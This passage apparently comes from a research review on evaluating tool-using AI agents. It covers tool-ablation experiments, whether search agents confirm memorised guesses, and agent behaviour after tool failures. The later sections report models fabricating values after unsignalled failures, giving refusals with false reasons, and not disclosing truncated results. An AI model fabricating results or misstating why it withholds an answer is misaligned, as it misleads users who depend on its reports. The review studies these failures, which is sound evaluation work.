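A dummy tool affects everything the model does after the first call. Guo and colleagues made a narrower change by editing completed runs. In one version, they kept the agent's call, including its code, and replaced the result with an empty placeholder. In the other, they deleted the call and kept the result. The agent then wrote a new final answer from each edited trace.

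They measured how often the new answer got the same mark as the original one, whether that mark was correct or incorrect. The table gives this agreement in percent, along with the agreement when code was forbidden from the start:

| | Call only | Result only | Code forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, photographs | 90.0 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| DeepEyesV2, text recognition | 93.9 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| DeepEyesV2, charts | 90.8 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
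| DeepEyesV2, mathematics and logic | 82.9 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| Thyme, photographs | 99.2 | 99.4 | 92.4 |
| Thyme, text recognition | 96.5 | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| Thyme, charts | 95.9 | 96.3 | 93.0 |
| Thyme, mathematics and logic | 88.8 | 89.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyesV2's behavior changed less when its tool calls were kept and the results deleted than when the results were kept and the calls deleted. Deleting the results even raised its score slightly, from 82.20 to 83.77 percent, on V\*Bench, a test of finding small details in large photographs. One possible reason is that writing the code itself helps the model, because it has to decide what to measure or calculate. A result may also be hard to interpret without the call that produced it. But the results did help on the diagram problems of MathVerse, where deleting them lowered DeepEyesV2's score from 52.21 to 47.99 percent.

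The evidence for Guo and colleagues' conclusion that Thyme depends more on the results than on the calls is weak, because Thyme made so few calls. In mathematics and logic it called a tool in 123 runs out of more than 15,000, so the edits could have affected fewer than 1 percent of runs. Yet more than 10 percent of the marks changed, so most of those changes must have another cause, such as ordinary variation between runs.

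### Unnecessary tools and unused tools

When a model succeeds without a tool, the tool was not necessary, but the model may still have used its result when it was available. Let $Y(o)$ be the model's final answer when the tool returns $o$, and $Y(\varnothing)$ its answer with no tool. The tool was necessary if $Y(o)$ is correct for the real result $o$ and $Y(\varnothing)$ is wrong. The model used the real result if some other result $o'$ would have changed the answer, so that $Y(o') \neq Y(o)$.

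Suppose a model answers 10 to the primes question when Python returns 10, answers 10 with no tool, and answers 9 when Python returns 9. Its correct answer came from the tool, but removing Python would show only that the model did not need it. To test whether the model used the result, one has to change the result and keep the tool. A model that still answers 10 when Python returns 9 is harder to classify, because it may have read the 9 and corrected it, as in the override run.

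In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran both tests with the same prompt and agent loop. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o had an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100) of 65.8 with correct search results, 52.7 when the tool returned no evidence, and 2.8 when it kept returning misleading passages. So GPT-4o could get most of its score without evidence from the tool, but it relied almost completely on that evidence when the tool returned it. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern with a calculator on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 83 percent with correct results, 52 percent without results, and 14 percent with misleading ones.

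*When Tools Lie* (2026), which tested two of Anthropic's Claude models on mathematics, suggests that misleading tool results have a weaker effect on newer models. Claude Haiku answered all 28 graded problems correctly with sound tool results and 21 of 29 with corrupted ones. Claude Sonnet answered all 31 correctly with sound results and 22 of 27 with corrupted ones. The samples are small, but the drops indicate that both models were using at least some of the results. Both still answered most problems correctly when the results were corrupted, presumably by checking or overruling the tool.

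The difference between using a tool and needing it also explains a seemingly odd finding by Guo and colleagues. They had an LLM judge label what each tool call contributed, and it counted a contribution as genuine only if the result was new, correct and properly used. With code forbidden, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7 percent of the problems in its genuine group, and Thyme solved 79.4 percent. The judge was not necessarily wrong about these runs, because an agent can learn something new from a cropped image, use it correctly, and still have another way to the answer.

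Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, measure both properties for each individual call. They stop a run just before the model crops an image and compare three continuations: the model answers at once, it gets the real crop, or it gets random patches of the same size from the same image. If $U$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct option, the two measures are

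$$D = U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{now}}, \qquad E = U_{\text{real}} - \bar{U}_{\text{random}}.$$

A positive $D$ means the model did better with the call than it would have done by answering immediately. A positive $E$ means the content of the crop helped. If only $D$ is positive, looking at any part of the image would have helped as much. If only $E$ is positive, the crop was informative but the model could already answer. In one partly trained model, just 10 to 12 percent of calls exceeded a small threshold on both measures.

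That share is not directly comparable with Guo and colleagues' figures. Peng and colleagues count a call as needed if it makes the model more confident in an answer it would have got right anyway, which is a weaker condition than turning a wrong answer into a correct one. Their method also requires access to the model's probabilities. It suits cropping because a random patch can easily replace the cropped image, but a random substitute for a bank balance or a search result is much harder to choose.

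Testing one call at a time can also make a needed call look useless if another call returned the same result. *$R^2$* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a related measure, which compares how probable the model's next piece of reasoning is after the real crop and after random ones. The paper describes a run in which the model twice asked for the same box to be drawn on an image. Each call scored almost zero because when one result was replaced, the other was still there. The model may still have needed one of them.

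### What a tool-free run can and can't show

An agent trained to use tools may do badly without them for reasons other than the missing results. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the run with code forbidden a diagnostic rather than a proper control. Their figures for Thyme suggest the effect can be large. On MathVerse, Thyme scored 47.3 percent as released and 41.6 percent with code forbidden, a drop of 5.7 points. But it had called a tool on only 48 of the 3,940 problems. Even if all those calls had been essential, losing them would have lowered the score by only 1.2 points, so most of the drop must come from the changed prompt or from chance.

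DeepEyesV2's results on TreeBench raise a similar doubt. Its score fell from 41.5 to 33.1 percent when code was forbidden, but the text-only model scored 42.2 percent. That model was trained differently, so the comparison isn't conclusive. It does show that a model of this size can reach such a score without tools, which makes a drop in a trained agent's score weaker evidence that tools are needed than it seems.

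The measured benefit of a tool also depends on what the prompt says when the model can't use it. Ma and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL's average accuracy was 61.2 percent with the tool, 53.0 percent when the prompt did not mention a tool, and 40.0 percent when the prompt described the tool but forbade its use. The tool's benefit is therefore 8.2 points compared with the prompt that doesn't mention it, and 21.2 points compared with the prompt that forbids it. Ma and colleagues prefer the first comparison because the second counts recovery from an artificial handicap as a gain. Their choice seems right for measuring how much the model needs the tool.

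When an agent has several tools, one can remove all of them or only some. *TopoBench* (2026) tested a model on 50 hard puzzles that involve connecting islands with bridges. The model solved 40 percent with no tools, but only 26 percent with tools for making moves and drawing the board. Adding a tool that summarised the state of the puzzle in numbers raised the figure to 42 percent. The drop and the rise amount to only seven and eight puzzles, but comparing no tools with just one set of tools would still be a poor guide to what each tool does.

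A tool can also contribute before the test begins. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that could use image tools during training gradually stopped calling them. It still finished 1.1 percent ahead of an otherwise identical agent that had never had tools. Removing the tools at test time would not reveal this contribution, because the agent had already stopped using them.

Chance is a problem for every method that compares single runs. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, with or without tools. One run of each kind will put the question in the "correct only with tools" row a quarter of the time, and in the "correct only without tools" row equally often. Chance alone tends to make the two rows equal, which is roughly what the table for DeepEyesV2 and Thyme shows. Tools may account for some of the 9.3 and 9.4 percent in those rows, but single runs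 can't show how much. Chance also inflates the overlap when there are two tool-free settings, because two attempts at an even-chance question have a three-in-four chance of at least one success.

Running each question several times with and without tools helps show whether the tools contributed. Zhao and colleagues ran each question five times each way. They counted a question as benefiting from tools if the model was correct at least four times with them and at most twice without, and called a tool in at least three of the runs where it had them. If the model had a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly either way, this rule would wrongly count the question as benefiting at most about 9 percent of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, at most 12.44 percent of the questions on any of seven image benchmarks benefited. On four of the benchmarks, the largest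 group was questions that the model reliably answered correctly with or without tools.

A strict rule misses moderate benefits, however. On V\*Bench, no question met Zhao and colleagues' criteria, yet the same model scored 84.29 percent with tools and 74.87 percent without. Tools that raise a model from three correct answers in five to five in five on a question are clearly useful, but Zhao and colleagues' rule classifies that question as "ambiguous", along with 19.37 percent of the benchmark. When a different agent, Mini-o3, supplied the runs with tools, 12.04 percent of the V\*Bench questions met the criteria. Whether a question needs a tool therefore depends on both the question and the model, and researchers have to measure it again for each new model.

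### Do the findings hold for frontier models?

All the models in Guo and colleagues' study and in *Are Tools All We Need?* are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models know more, which should make more of their calls redundant on the same questions. But they are also better at calling tools, and people give them longer and harder tasks, both of which should make fewer calls redundant. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without ablations on newer models, and published ones seem to be rare.

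One exception is *SimuVerity* (2026), where a frontier model plainly needed its tool. It asks agents to build engineering models in the simulation software Simulink. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 78.46 on ten tasks with all its tools, but only 7.88 when it could no longer run simulations to check its work and kept its other tools. Without simulations, only a third of its runs produced a model that Simulink could execute. The agent had done well on these ten tasks before, so its score was likely to fall somewhat on a second attempt, but hardly by 70 points.

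However, these tasks are very different from the short questions that final-answer graders usually mark. A model can remember a date or a count, but not whether a design it has just written will run. Ablations of web search are a closer test, because the model may already remember the answer.

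## Do search agents find answers or confirm what they already know?

A search agent can reach a correct answer by following the clues in a question from page to page, or by guessing the answer at the start and searching for pages that confirm it. Checking a guess is fine, but people use benchmarks such as BrowseComp to compare how well agents find obscure facts, and an agent that starts with the right guess hasn't had to find much.

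*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports three tests of whether agents find answers or confirm what they already know. The researchers first removed all the tools, then only the documents that supported the answers, and finally examined the traces of ordinary runs. They concluded that agents suffer from "intrinsic knowledge dependence", meaning that agents form guesses from what they learned in training and use the web mainly to confirm them. The researchers then built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, from facts too recent for the models to have learned.

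### Answering without tools

In the first test, six models worked closed-book on questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. Each model had four tries per question, and a question counted as solved if any try was correct (pass@4). Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, scores ranged from 20.4 to 62.0 percent and averaged 38.9 percent.

On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score, 44.5 percent, and tools added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 20.4 percent and gained 49.4 points. With tools, the two models were only about three points apart, so their final scores did not show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had depended on the web much more. On Humanity's Last Exam, three models gained only 5.8, 8.0 and 9.0 points from tools. The exam was never meant to need tools, so these smaller gains are less surprising.

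Counting the best of four tries makes these figures higher than a single try would. If a model has the same chance $p$ of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1 - (1 - p)^4.$$

A pass@4 score of 44.5 percent could come from a model that gets the same 44.5 percent of questions right every time, or from one with a 13.7 percent chance of getting any question right on each try. The average accuracy of a single try lies between a quarter of pass@4 and the full pass@4, so MiniMax's is between 11.1 and 44.5 percent. Comparing its pass@4 score with its BrowseComp score of 60.4 percent with tools would therefore be misleading, because the BrowseComp score is an average over single tries.

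The closed-book prompt also told the models to make their best educated guess when unsure. Humanity's Last Exam includes multiple-choice questions, and with five options, four independent random guesses would include the right answer 59 percent of the time. BrowseComp's answers are much harder to guess blindly, but a model can still name four different candidates and get credit if one is right. Pass@4 is therefore a poor measure of how often a model knows the answer, but a fair measure of how often its memory puts the right answer among a few candidates that an agent could check by searching.

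Models also differ greatly in how much they can answer from memory. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 12 mostly small systems on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, and their closed-book scores were almost always close to zero. The same systems answered many questions from the older HotpotQA without help. GPT-5-mini got 60 percent of them right even when every document its search tool returned was false. The paper concludes that nobody should evaluate search agents on HotpotQA without a closed-book baseline. For larger models, the same advice now seems to apply to BrowseComp.

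### Searching with the evidence removed

The second test used BrowseComp-Plus because its creators had marked which documents support each answer. The researchers deleted those documents from the search index and left the irrelevant ones, along with "hard negatives" that look relevant but don't help. The agents could still search as usual. These are the pass@4 scores in percent:

| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents |
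|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model scored much worse with a useless search than it did closed-book. An agent that ignored its search results should have scored about the same, so searching changed the agents' answers, often for the worse. On at least 36.5 percent of the questions, MiniMax found the answer in one or more of its four tries without tools and in none of its four tries with the useless search. The researchers attribute the drop to agents looking for support for a guess and drifting towards one of the near misses when they find none.

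Some of the drop may instead come from differences between the prompts. The closed-book prompt required a guess, but the standard search prompt told agents to cross-check sources, avoid unsupported speculation and answer once they had enough information. An agent that follows those instructions and reports that it found no support will score zero, although many users would prefer that answer to a guess.

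Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found that unhelpful text makes some models much more cautious. The model Gemma 4 declined to answer 57.8 percent of the time when given passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, compared with 8.5 percent when given no passages. The mix of prompts differed slightly between the two conditions, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Another model, Nemotron, almost never declined in either condition.

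A cleaner version of the test would use the same prompt throughout and compare a search that returns useless text with one that returns nothing. GPT-4o performed much worse on misleading passages even though its prompt stayed the same, as described in the previous section. Returned text can therefore hurt performance by itself, though it isn't clear how much of the 20-point average drop it caused here.

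Agents can also start with a correct guess and fail to give it as their answer, even when the evidence is available. In another experiment, Pagadala and colleagues inserted the correct answer into the conversation as a tentative guess, then let the agent search a collection that contained the supporting documents. Accuracy rose from 29 to 46 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 13 to 34 percent for Nemotron, but both agents still failed to give the right answer in more than half of the runs. Some of those runs ended without a properly formatted answer, but if these agents mainly use search to confirm guesses, they still do it unreliably.

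### Where the queries come from

For the third test, the researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. They called a query model-originated if that information appeared first in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it appeared first in a search result. More than half of the queries were model-originated for every model they examined, and the share rose above 60 percent late in the runs.

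*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. Annotators examined 100 runs by five agents, with half of the runs on BrowseComp, and linked each query and final answer to its visible sources. Of the 7,432 links, 71.4 percent were to earlier search results and only 8.8 percent were to prior knowledge, meaning content that appeared in neither the question nor the results. Even if each prior-knowledge link belonged to a different query, only 16 percent of the 4,109 queries would have one.

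The two studies tested different agents, and about 60 percent of the queries in the annotated runs came from one agent, MiroThinker, which searches for an unusually long time. The labelling rules also differ. *LiveBrowseComp* sorts whole queries into two groups, with no separate group for queries that reuse clues from the question. Sang and colleagues divide each query into parts and attribute a part to prior knowledge only if it has no other source. This makes "more than half" the least secure of the three results.

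However, the lower figure could be an underestimate. Sang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect an influence that never appears in the trace. A model might pick one of ten names in its search results because it matches an earlier guess, and the query would still count as coming from the results.

### Whether agents use the evidence they retrieve

*LiveBrowseComp* also measures how much of the supporting evidence agents use after retrieving it. It counts evidence as used if it appears in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, the four models used between 24.7 and 32.2 percent of the evidence they retrieved.

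The measure can miss documents that an agent uses. The agent may return to a document after more than three rounds, which is quite possible in runs with dozens of searches. It may also use a document to rule out a candidate or come up with the next query without mentioning it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that search Wikipedia, found that how useful a passage looks by itself doesn't predict its effect on the agent's later steps.

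Redundant documents can also make the rate too low. If three documents support the same fact and the agent cites only one, its rate could be one third even though it has missed nothing. The rate can be too high as well, because a fact in the model's reasoning may come from the model's prior beliefs rather than from the documents.

Experiments by Pagadala and colleagues suggest that search agents often fail to open the right page. The researchers placed a page containing the answer at the top of the agent's first search results, with a title and a short preview, but agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of runs. When the decisive passage was put directly into the conversation, accuracy was 51.0 percentage points higher for Qwen3.5 than with an irrelevant passage, and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron. These tests covered only about 25 questions, but a larger test without search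 also suggests that models can usually use evidence once it is in the conversation. Three of four models were still right at least 92 percent of the time when the conversation contained both the evidence and a confident statement of their own earlier wrong answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2 to 57.2 percent.

For most of these models, then, the main obstacle was retrieving the evidence. Once they had read it, they usually relied on it over their memory.

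### Questions too new to remember

Each of the 335 questions in the LiveBrowseComp benchmark depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The researchers started from recent records in six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. They discarded events that had attracted wide attention or whose details might still change. Reviewers then rejected a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent ones.

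In one example, the agent must name an art film about diaspora and the search for home, directed by and starring the same artist. One of the film's two production companies is named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every budget starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

Every model scored below 2 percent closed-book. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. These are six of them, with average scores over four tries in percent:

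| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The paper's abstract puts the drop at 25 to 40 points, but the scores in the paper show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of 28.6.

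The rankings changed too, though less than the paper suggests. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74 (1 means an identical order), compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. The published scores of the other ten models have a rank correlation of about 0.92. So BrowseComp seems to exaggerate how well agents search without greatly changing their ranking.

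### Does recency explain the drop?

Scores might also have fallen because the new questions are harder. To check this, the researchers asked people who had not helped write the questions to solve some from both benchmarks, using only web search and spending at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took similar amounts of time. Because people presumably knew few of the answers to either set, this is good evidence that the new questions are not harder in general.

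However, it doesn't show that recency alone caused the drop. The researchers chose the new facts for obscurity as well as recency, and both make it less likely that a model learned them in training. Leaked answers on the web may also have raised the older BrowseComp scores.

Closed-book knowledge also doesn't predict very well which models lost most. MiniMax M2.5 had more than twice the closed-book score of Kimi-K2.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, but their scores with search fell by similar amounts, 32.4 and 30.1 points. Memory may help an agent in ways that a closed-book test misses, such as suggesting which kind of source to look for. Alternatively, something else about the new questions may be hard for models but not for people.

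*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly replicates this result. Its 400 English and 400 Chinese questions also rest on recent, little-known facts, but AI agents wrote them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.2 percent on the English questions with tools and 9.0 percent without. It scored 14.0 percent on the Chinese questions without tools, so these questions are easier to answer from memory or by guessing than LiveBrowseComp's. People solved 22 percent of a sample within two hours.

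Three models scored 23 to 28 points lower on EvoBrowseComp's English questions than on BrowseComp, which is close to the drop on LiveBrowseComp. The comparison is rough, because the BrowseComp scores came from the developers' own reports and EvoBrowseComp allowed only 40 tool calls per question. That limit sharply lowered some models' scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5 percent at high reasoning effort but 16.5 percent at its maximum setting, where it exceeded the limit on three quarters of the questions.

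*LiveSearchBench* (2025) argued for fresh questions before either benchmark existed, on the grounds that static benchmarks risk testing what models memorised in training. But fresh questions go out of date as new models train on newer data, and replacing them takes a lot of human work or computing time. LiveBrowseComp needed several rounds of human checking, and EvoBrowseComp took about 40,000 hours of GPU time to build. Wang and colleagues plan to update EvoBrowseComp every year, removing any question that most of the leading models can by then answer without tools.

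## What do agents do when a tool fails?

The search agents in the previous section had working tools, even when researchers had removed the useful documents. Tools can also time out, crash, deny access or return incomplete data. An agent may then fix the problem, work around it, admit it or make something up. A final-answer grader can give several of these responses the same mark.

### Five responses to a failed call

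In the crash run of the primes question, Python returned an error instead of a count. The model could respond in at least five ways:

- It could retry, by importing the missing function and running the code again.
- It could switch to another tool, such as a web search for a list of primes.
- It could answer from memory, as it did in the crash run.
- It could report that the code failed and give no answer.
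- It could invent a number, perhaps adding that Python had returned it.

The grader marks a run correct if the agent gets 10 by retrying, switching tools or answering from memory. An agent that honestly reports the failure scores zero. The grader also gives full marks for an invented number that happens to be 10, and the trace may not show whether the model remembered the number or made it up.

A model can't have learned a bank balance in training, so if the tool for looking it up fails, any figure the model gives is made up.

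The best response also depends on the kind of failure. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes temporary failures, which a retry can fix, from permanent ones, which require another tool. If no other tool can do the job, the paper counts stopping as the right response.

After a tool fails, agents often keep trying without success. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools and sorted the failed runs by what happened after the first error. In 48.6 percent of them, the agent kept making many tool calls but never recovered. In another 26.7 percent, it stopped early or gave an invalid answer.

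### Why error counts say little

If an agent repairs a failed call, the error stays in the trace but does no harm to the answer.

In an early example, *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to write Python while solving mathematics problems. In one response, the model's code called a function, `greedy`, that it had not defined. Python returned an error, the model added the definition, and the new code ran. Training rewarded the model only for a correct boxed answer, whether or not its code ran.

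Feng and colleagues also checked whether the last piece of code in each response ran. On AIME problems, it ran in nearly 100 percent of the correct responses throughout training, and in a falling share of the incorrect ones. But in the smaller model that Bai and colleagues trained, the last piece of code failed in about a third of the correct responses. So even an error at the end of a run doesn't reliably indicate a wrong answer.

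Longer tasks show a similarly loose link between errors and success. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in 32 applications such as email, spreadsheets and online shops, with a script that checks the state of the applications at the end. Across models, they found no significant correlation between the success rate and how often tool calls failed during execution. Calls to tools that don't exist probably mattered more, since the leading models made few of them.

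Within their own runs, however, most models succeeded less often when there were tool errors than when there were none, and GPT-5 had the largest drop. Li and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding a tool harms performance. That is plausible, but harder tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the drop doesn't show how much the errors themselves lowered success.

Newer agents also recover from most errors within the same run, according to *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work. It reports that between 2.3 percent (GPT-5.4) and 12 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of tool calls failed. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar error rates on the tasks it completed and the tasks it failed.

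*StateMirror* (2026) reports a clearer difference for coding agents. It counts "hallucinated" tool calls, which rest on false assumptions about the agent's environment. Agents made at least one such call in 46.6 percent of failed runs and 32.3 percent of successful ones. These figures imply that runs with a hallucinated call succeeded about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 23 percent for runs without one. The calls are a weak warning sign, but a grader that failed every run containing one would reject nearly a third of the successful runs.

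Xu suggests measuring recovery instead. If $F_i$ is 1 when run $i$ contains at least one tool failure and 0 otherwise, and $V_i$ is the verdict on its final answer, the recovery rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i F_i V_i}{\sum_i F_i}.$$

*Bench2Robust* (2026) estimates the same kind of rate separately for each combination of tool and error. The recovery rate doesn't penalise an agent for errors it repaired, but it also counts the crash run as a recovery, even though the model never got Python to work. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by checking how the agent recovered, which is a form of process-level grading, covered in a later section.

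### Failures that the tool does not announce

An agent can only repair or report a failure it notices. A signalled failure comes with a visible sign, such as an error code or a timeout. In an unsignalled failure, the tool's reply has the status "ok" but contains nothing usable.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and colleagues compared signalled and unsignalled failures using 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as bank accounts, stock records and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value that only the tool could supply, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The harness forced the model to call the tool and returned an unusable reply to every call, including retries. Two of the eight types of failure were signalled and six were unsignalled.

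An LLM judge then gave each response one of four labels:

- An honest report withholds the value and blames the failed tool result.
- An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances".
- A hedged response gives a value and warns that it may be unreliable.
- A fabrication gives a value without a warning.

Sethi and colleagues count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. On 336 of the questions, the tool's description did not cover the value that the question asked for, so a model could truthfully refuse on those grounds. The main results therefore use the other 688. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the tool's value. It gave dishonest responses to 14.10 percent of the questions, or 97 responses, and all but one of these were fabrications. The rate depended heavily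 on the type of failure:

| Failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3 |
| Corrupted | Unreadable text in place of the value | 23.3 |
| Stale | Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6 |
| Wrong structure | A reply without the necessary field | 14.0 |
| Empty | No data | 8.1 |
| Truncated | A reply that stops before the value | 3.5 |
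| Server error | An error status (signalled) | 0.0 |
| Timeout | An error status (signalled) | 0.0 |

The model was never dishonest about a signalled failure under this prompt, and its average over the six unsignalled types was 18.8 percent.

"Dishonest" is a strong word for some of these responses, because a fabrication can be either a value the model invented or an unusable value it passed on as the answer. Telling a user that the balance is "#Zx!!" counts as a fabrication, although few users would believe it. The two failure types with the highest rates both replace the value with something the model can repeat. Because the rates combine invention and repetition, they don't show how often the model made up a believable number.

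The behaviour occurred with several different prompts. With a neutral prompt, the rate was 10.17 percent. With the standard prompts of three agent frameworks (software packages for building agents), it ranged from 12.06 to 24.67 percent, though two of these tests used a simpler procedure. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none included instructions for handling a tool failure.

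They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a smaller set of prompts. All three had fabrication rates 6 to 17 percentage points higher when the prompt told them to rely on the tool's value. None of the four models is close to the best available in late 2026, so current models may well fabricate less often.

The most effective remedy was to make the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. This cut the rate from 14.10 to 0.87 percent, or from 97 responses to 6. An instruction to verify the reply, without the status line, cut the rate only to 6.54 percent. Sethi and colleagues argue that the status line works because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering.

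They may be right, but the added text also included instructions to look out for errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which are nearly the same failures as in the test. The test had no working tool calls, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have scored perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show whether the status line makes models reject good data.

### Incomplete data that looks complete

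Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents longer tasks, each with another way to reach the answer. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server, and the researchers introduced nine types of fault. Of the 2,100 runs, 45.6 percent ended in a correct answer, 37.1 percent in an honest failure and 17.3 percent in a fabrication.

Two agents with similar success rates differed widely in how often they fabricated. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6 percent of runs and fabricated in 5.5 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 62.9 percent and fabricated in 19.0 percent. Fabrications made up about a sixth of DeepSeek's failures and about half of Claude's, a difference that a final-answer score would not show.

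In these tasks, agents sometimes fabricated answers even when the failure was signalled. They did so in 15.3 percent of runs with a denied permission and 14.7 percent of runs with a timeout. This seems to conflict with the zeros in Sethi and colleagues' results, but Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong value as a fabrication, including an honest mistake made while working around the fault. Longer tasks also give an agent other data it can use to construct an answer.

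The highest fabrication rate, 38.3 percent, came from partial results that looked complete. In one run, the agent added up half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. The truncated replies in Sethi and colleagues' study were visibly missing the value, which probably explains why the model answered dishonestly after only 3.5 percent of them.

Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in each task and changed only the content of the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs with misleading partial data, about 20 percent with a valid but empty result, and 16.0 percent with an explicit denial. An empty reply was therefore not much worse than an error message, while data that looked usable led to the most fabrication.

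Agents rarely questioned partial or malformed data from a tool. In 91 percent of runs with such data, they repeated the call at most once. A prompt telling them to report unavailable data and never fabricate values lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3 to 13.7 percent, but it did not help with partial results, since an agent can't report missing data if it doesn't know that anything is missing.

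These runs give another reason not to count errors. When a fault was permanent, agents that retried the same visibly failing call three or more times fabricated least often, in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for agents that retried it once or not at all. The runs with the most retries also had the fewest correct answers.

Larger and newer models have similar trouble. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark called ToolMaze, in which some tool calls return error messages and others return well-formed but wrong values, such as a negative number of items in stock. They tested each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover. These are the success rates of two models in percent:

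| | No failure | Error, temporary | Error, permanent | Wrong value, temporary | Wrong value, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 | 27.00 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | – | 75.50 | 39.50 | 27.75 | 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 | 30.00 | 6.75 | 9.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with warning | – | 65.25 | 42.50 | 43.25 | 34.00 |

Without a warning, both models failed more than 90 percent of the tasks in which a tool returned wrong values, even when one retry would have returned the right value. The warning helped a lot, which suggests that models fail partly because they don't expect bad data. Similarly, *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed four stages of tool use in seven models and found that disturbed tool outputs were the main weakness.

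### Silent failures in real software

Researchers created all the failures in these experiments on purpose. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for existing failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects AI agents to scientific databases. They call a failure silent if the call appears to succeed but returns information that is not good enough for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the problem to the agent or user. For example, a database may return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records".

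Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases on 15 scientific resources. Of these, 52 arose in the interface that other software uses to query the resource, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects this interface to the agent. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, dropped a field showing which submissions contributed to a variant's overall classification, so an agent using it could not tell those submissions from the rest. Only a few failures came from an agent misinterpreting a complete result.

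Each test case began with a suspected failure, so the 91 failures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They do show that software people already give to agents can fail without signalling it. Singh and colleagues also noticed that their Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agent generally disclosed "loud" failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not disclose silent ones, such as truncated results. They did not measure how often this happened, but the pattern agrees with Sethi and colleagues' experiment.

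### Can an invented value earn a mark?

In Sethi and colleagues' test, a fabricated answer could almost never be correct, because a model can't guess the balance of a fictional account. A final-answer grader would therefore mark a fabricated balance and an honest report of the tool failure as equally incorrect.

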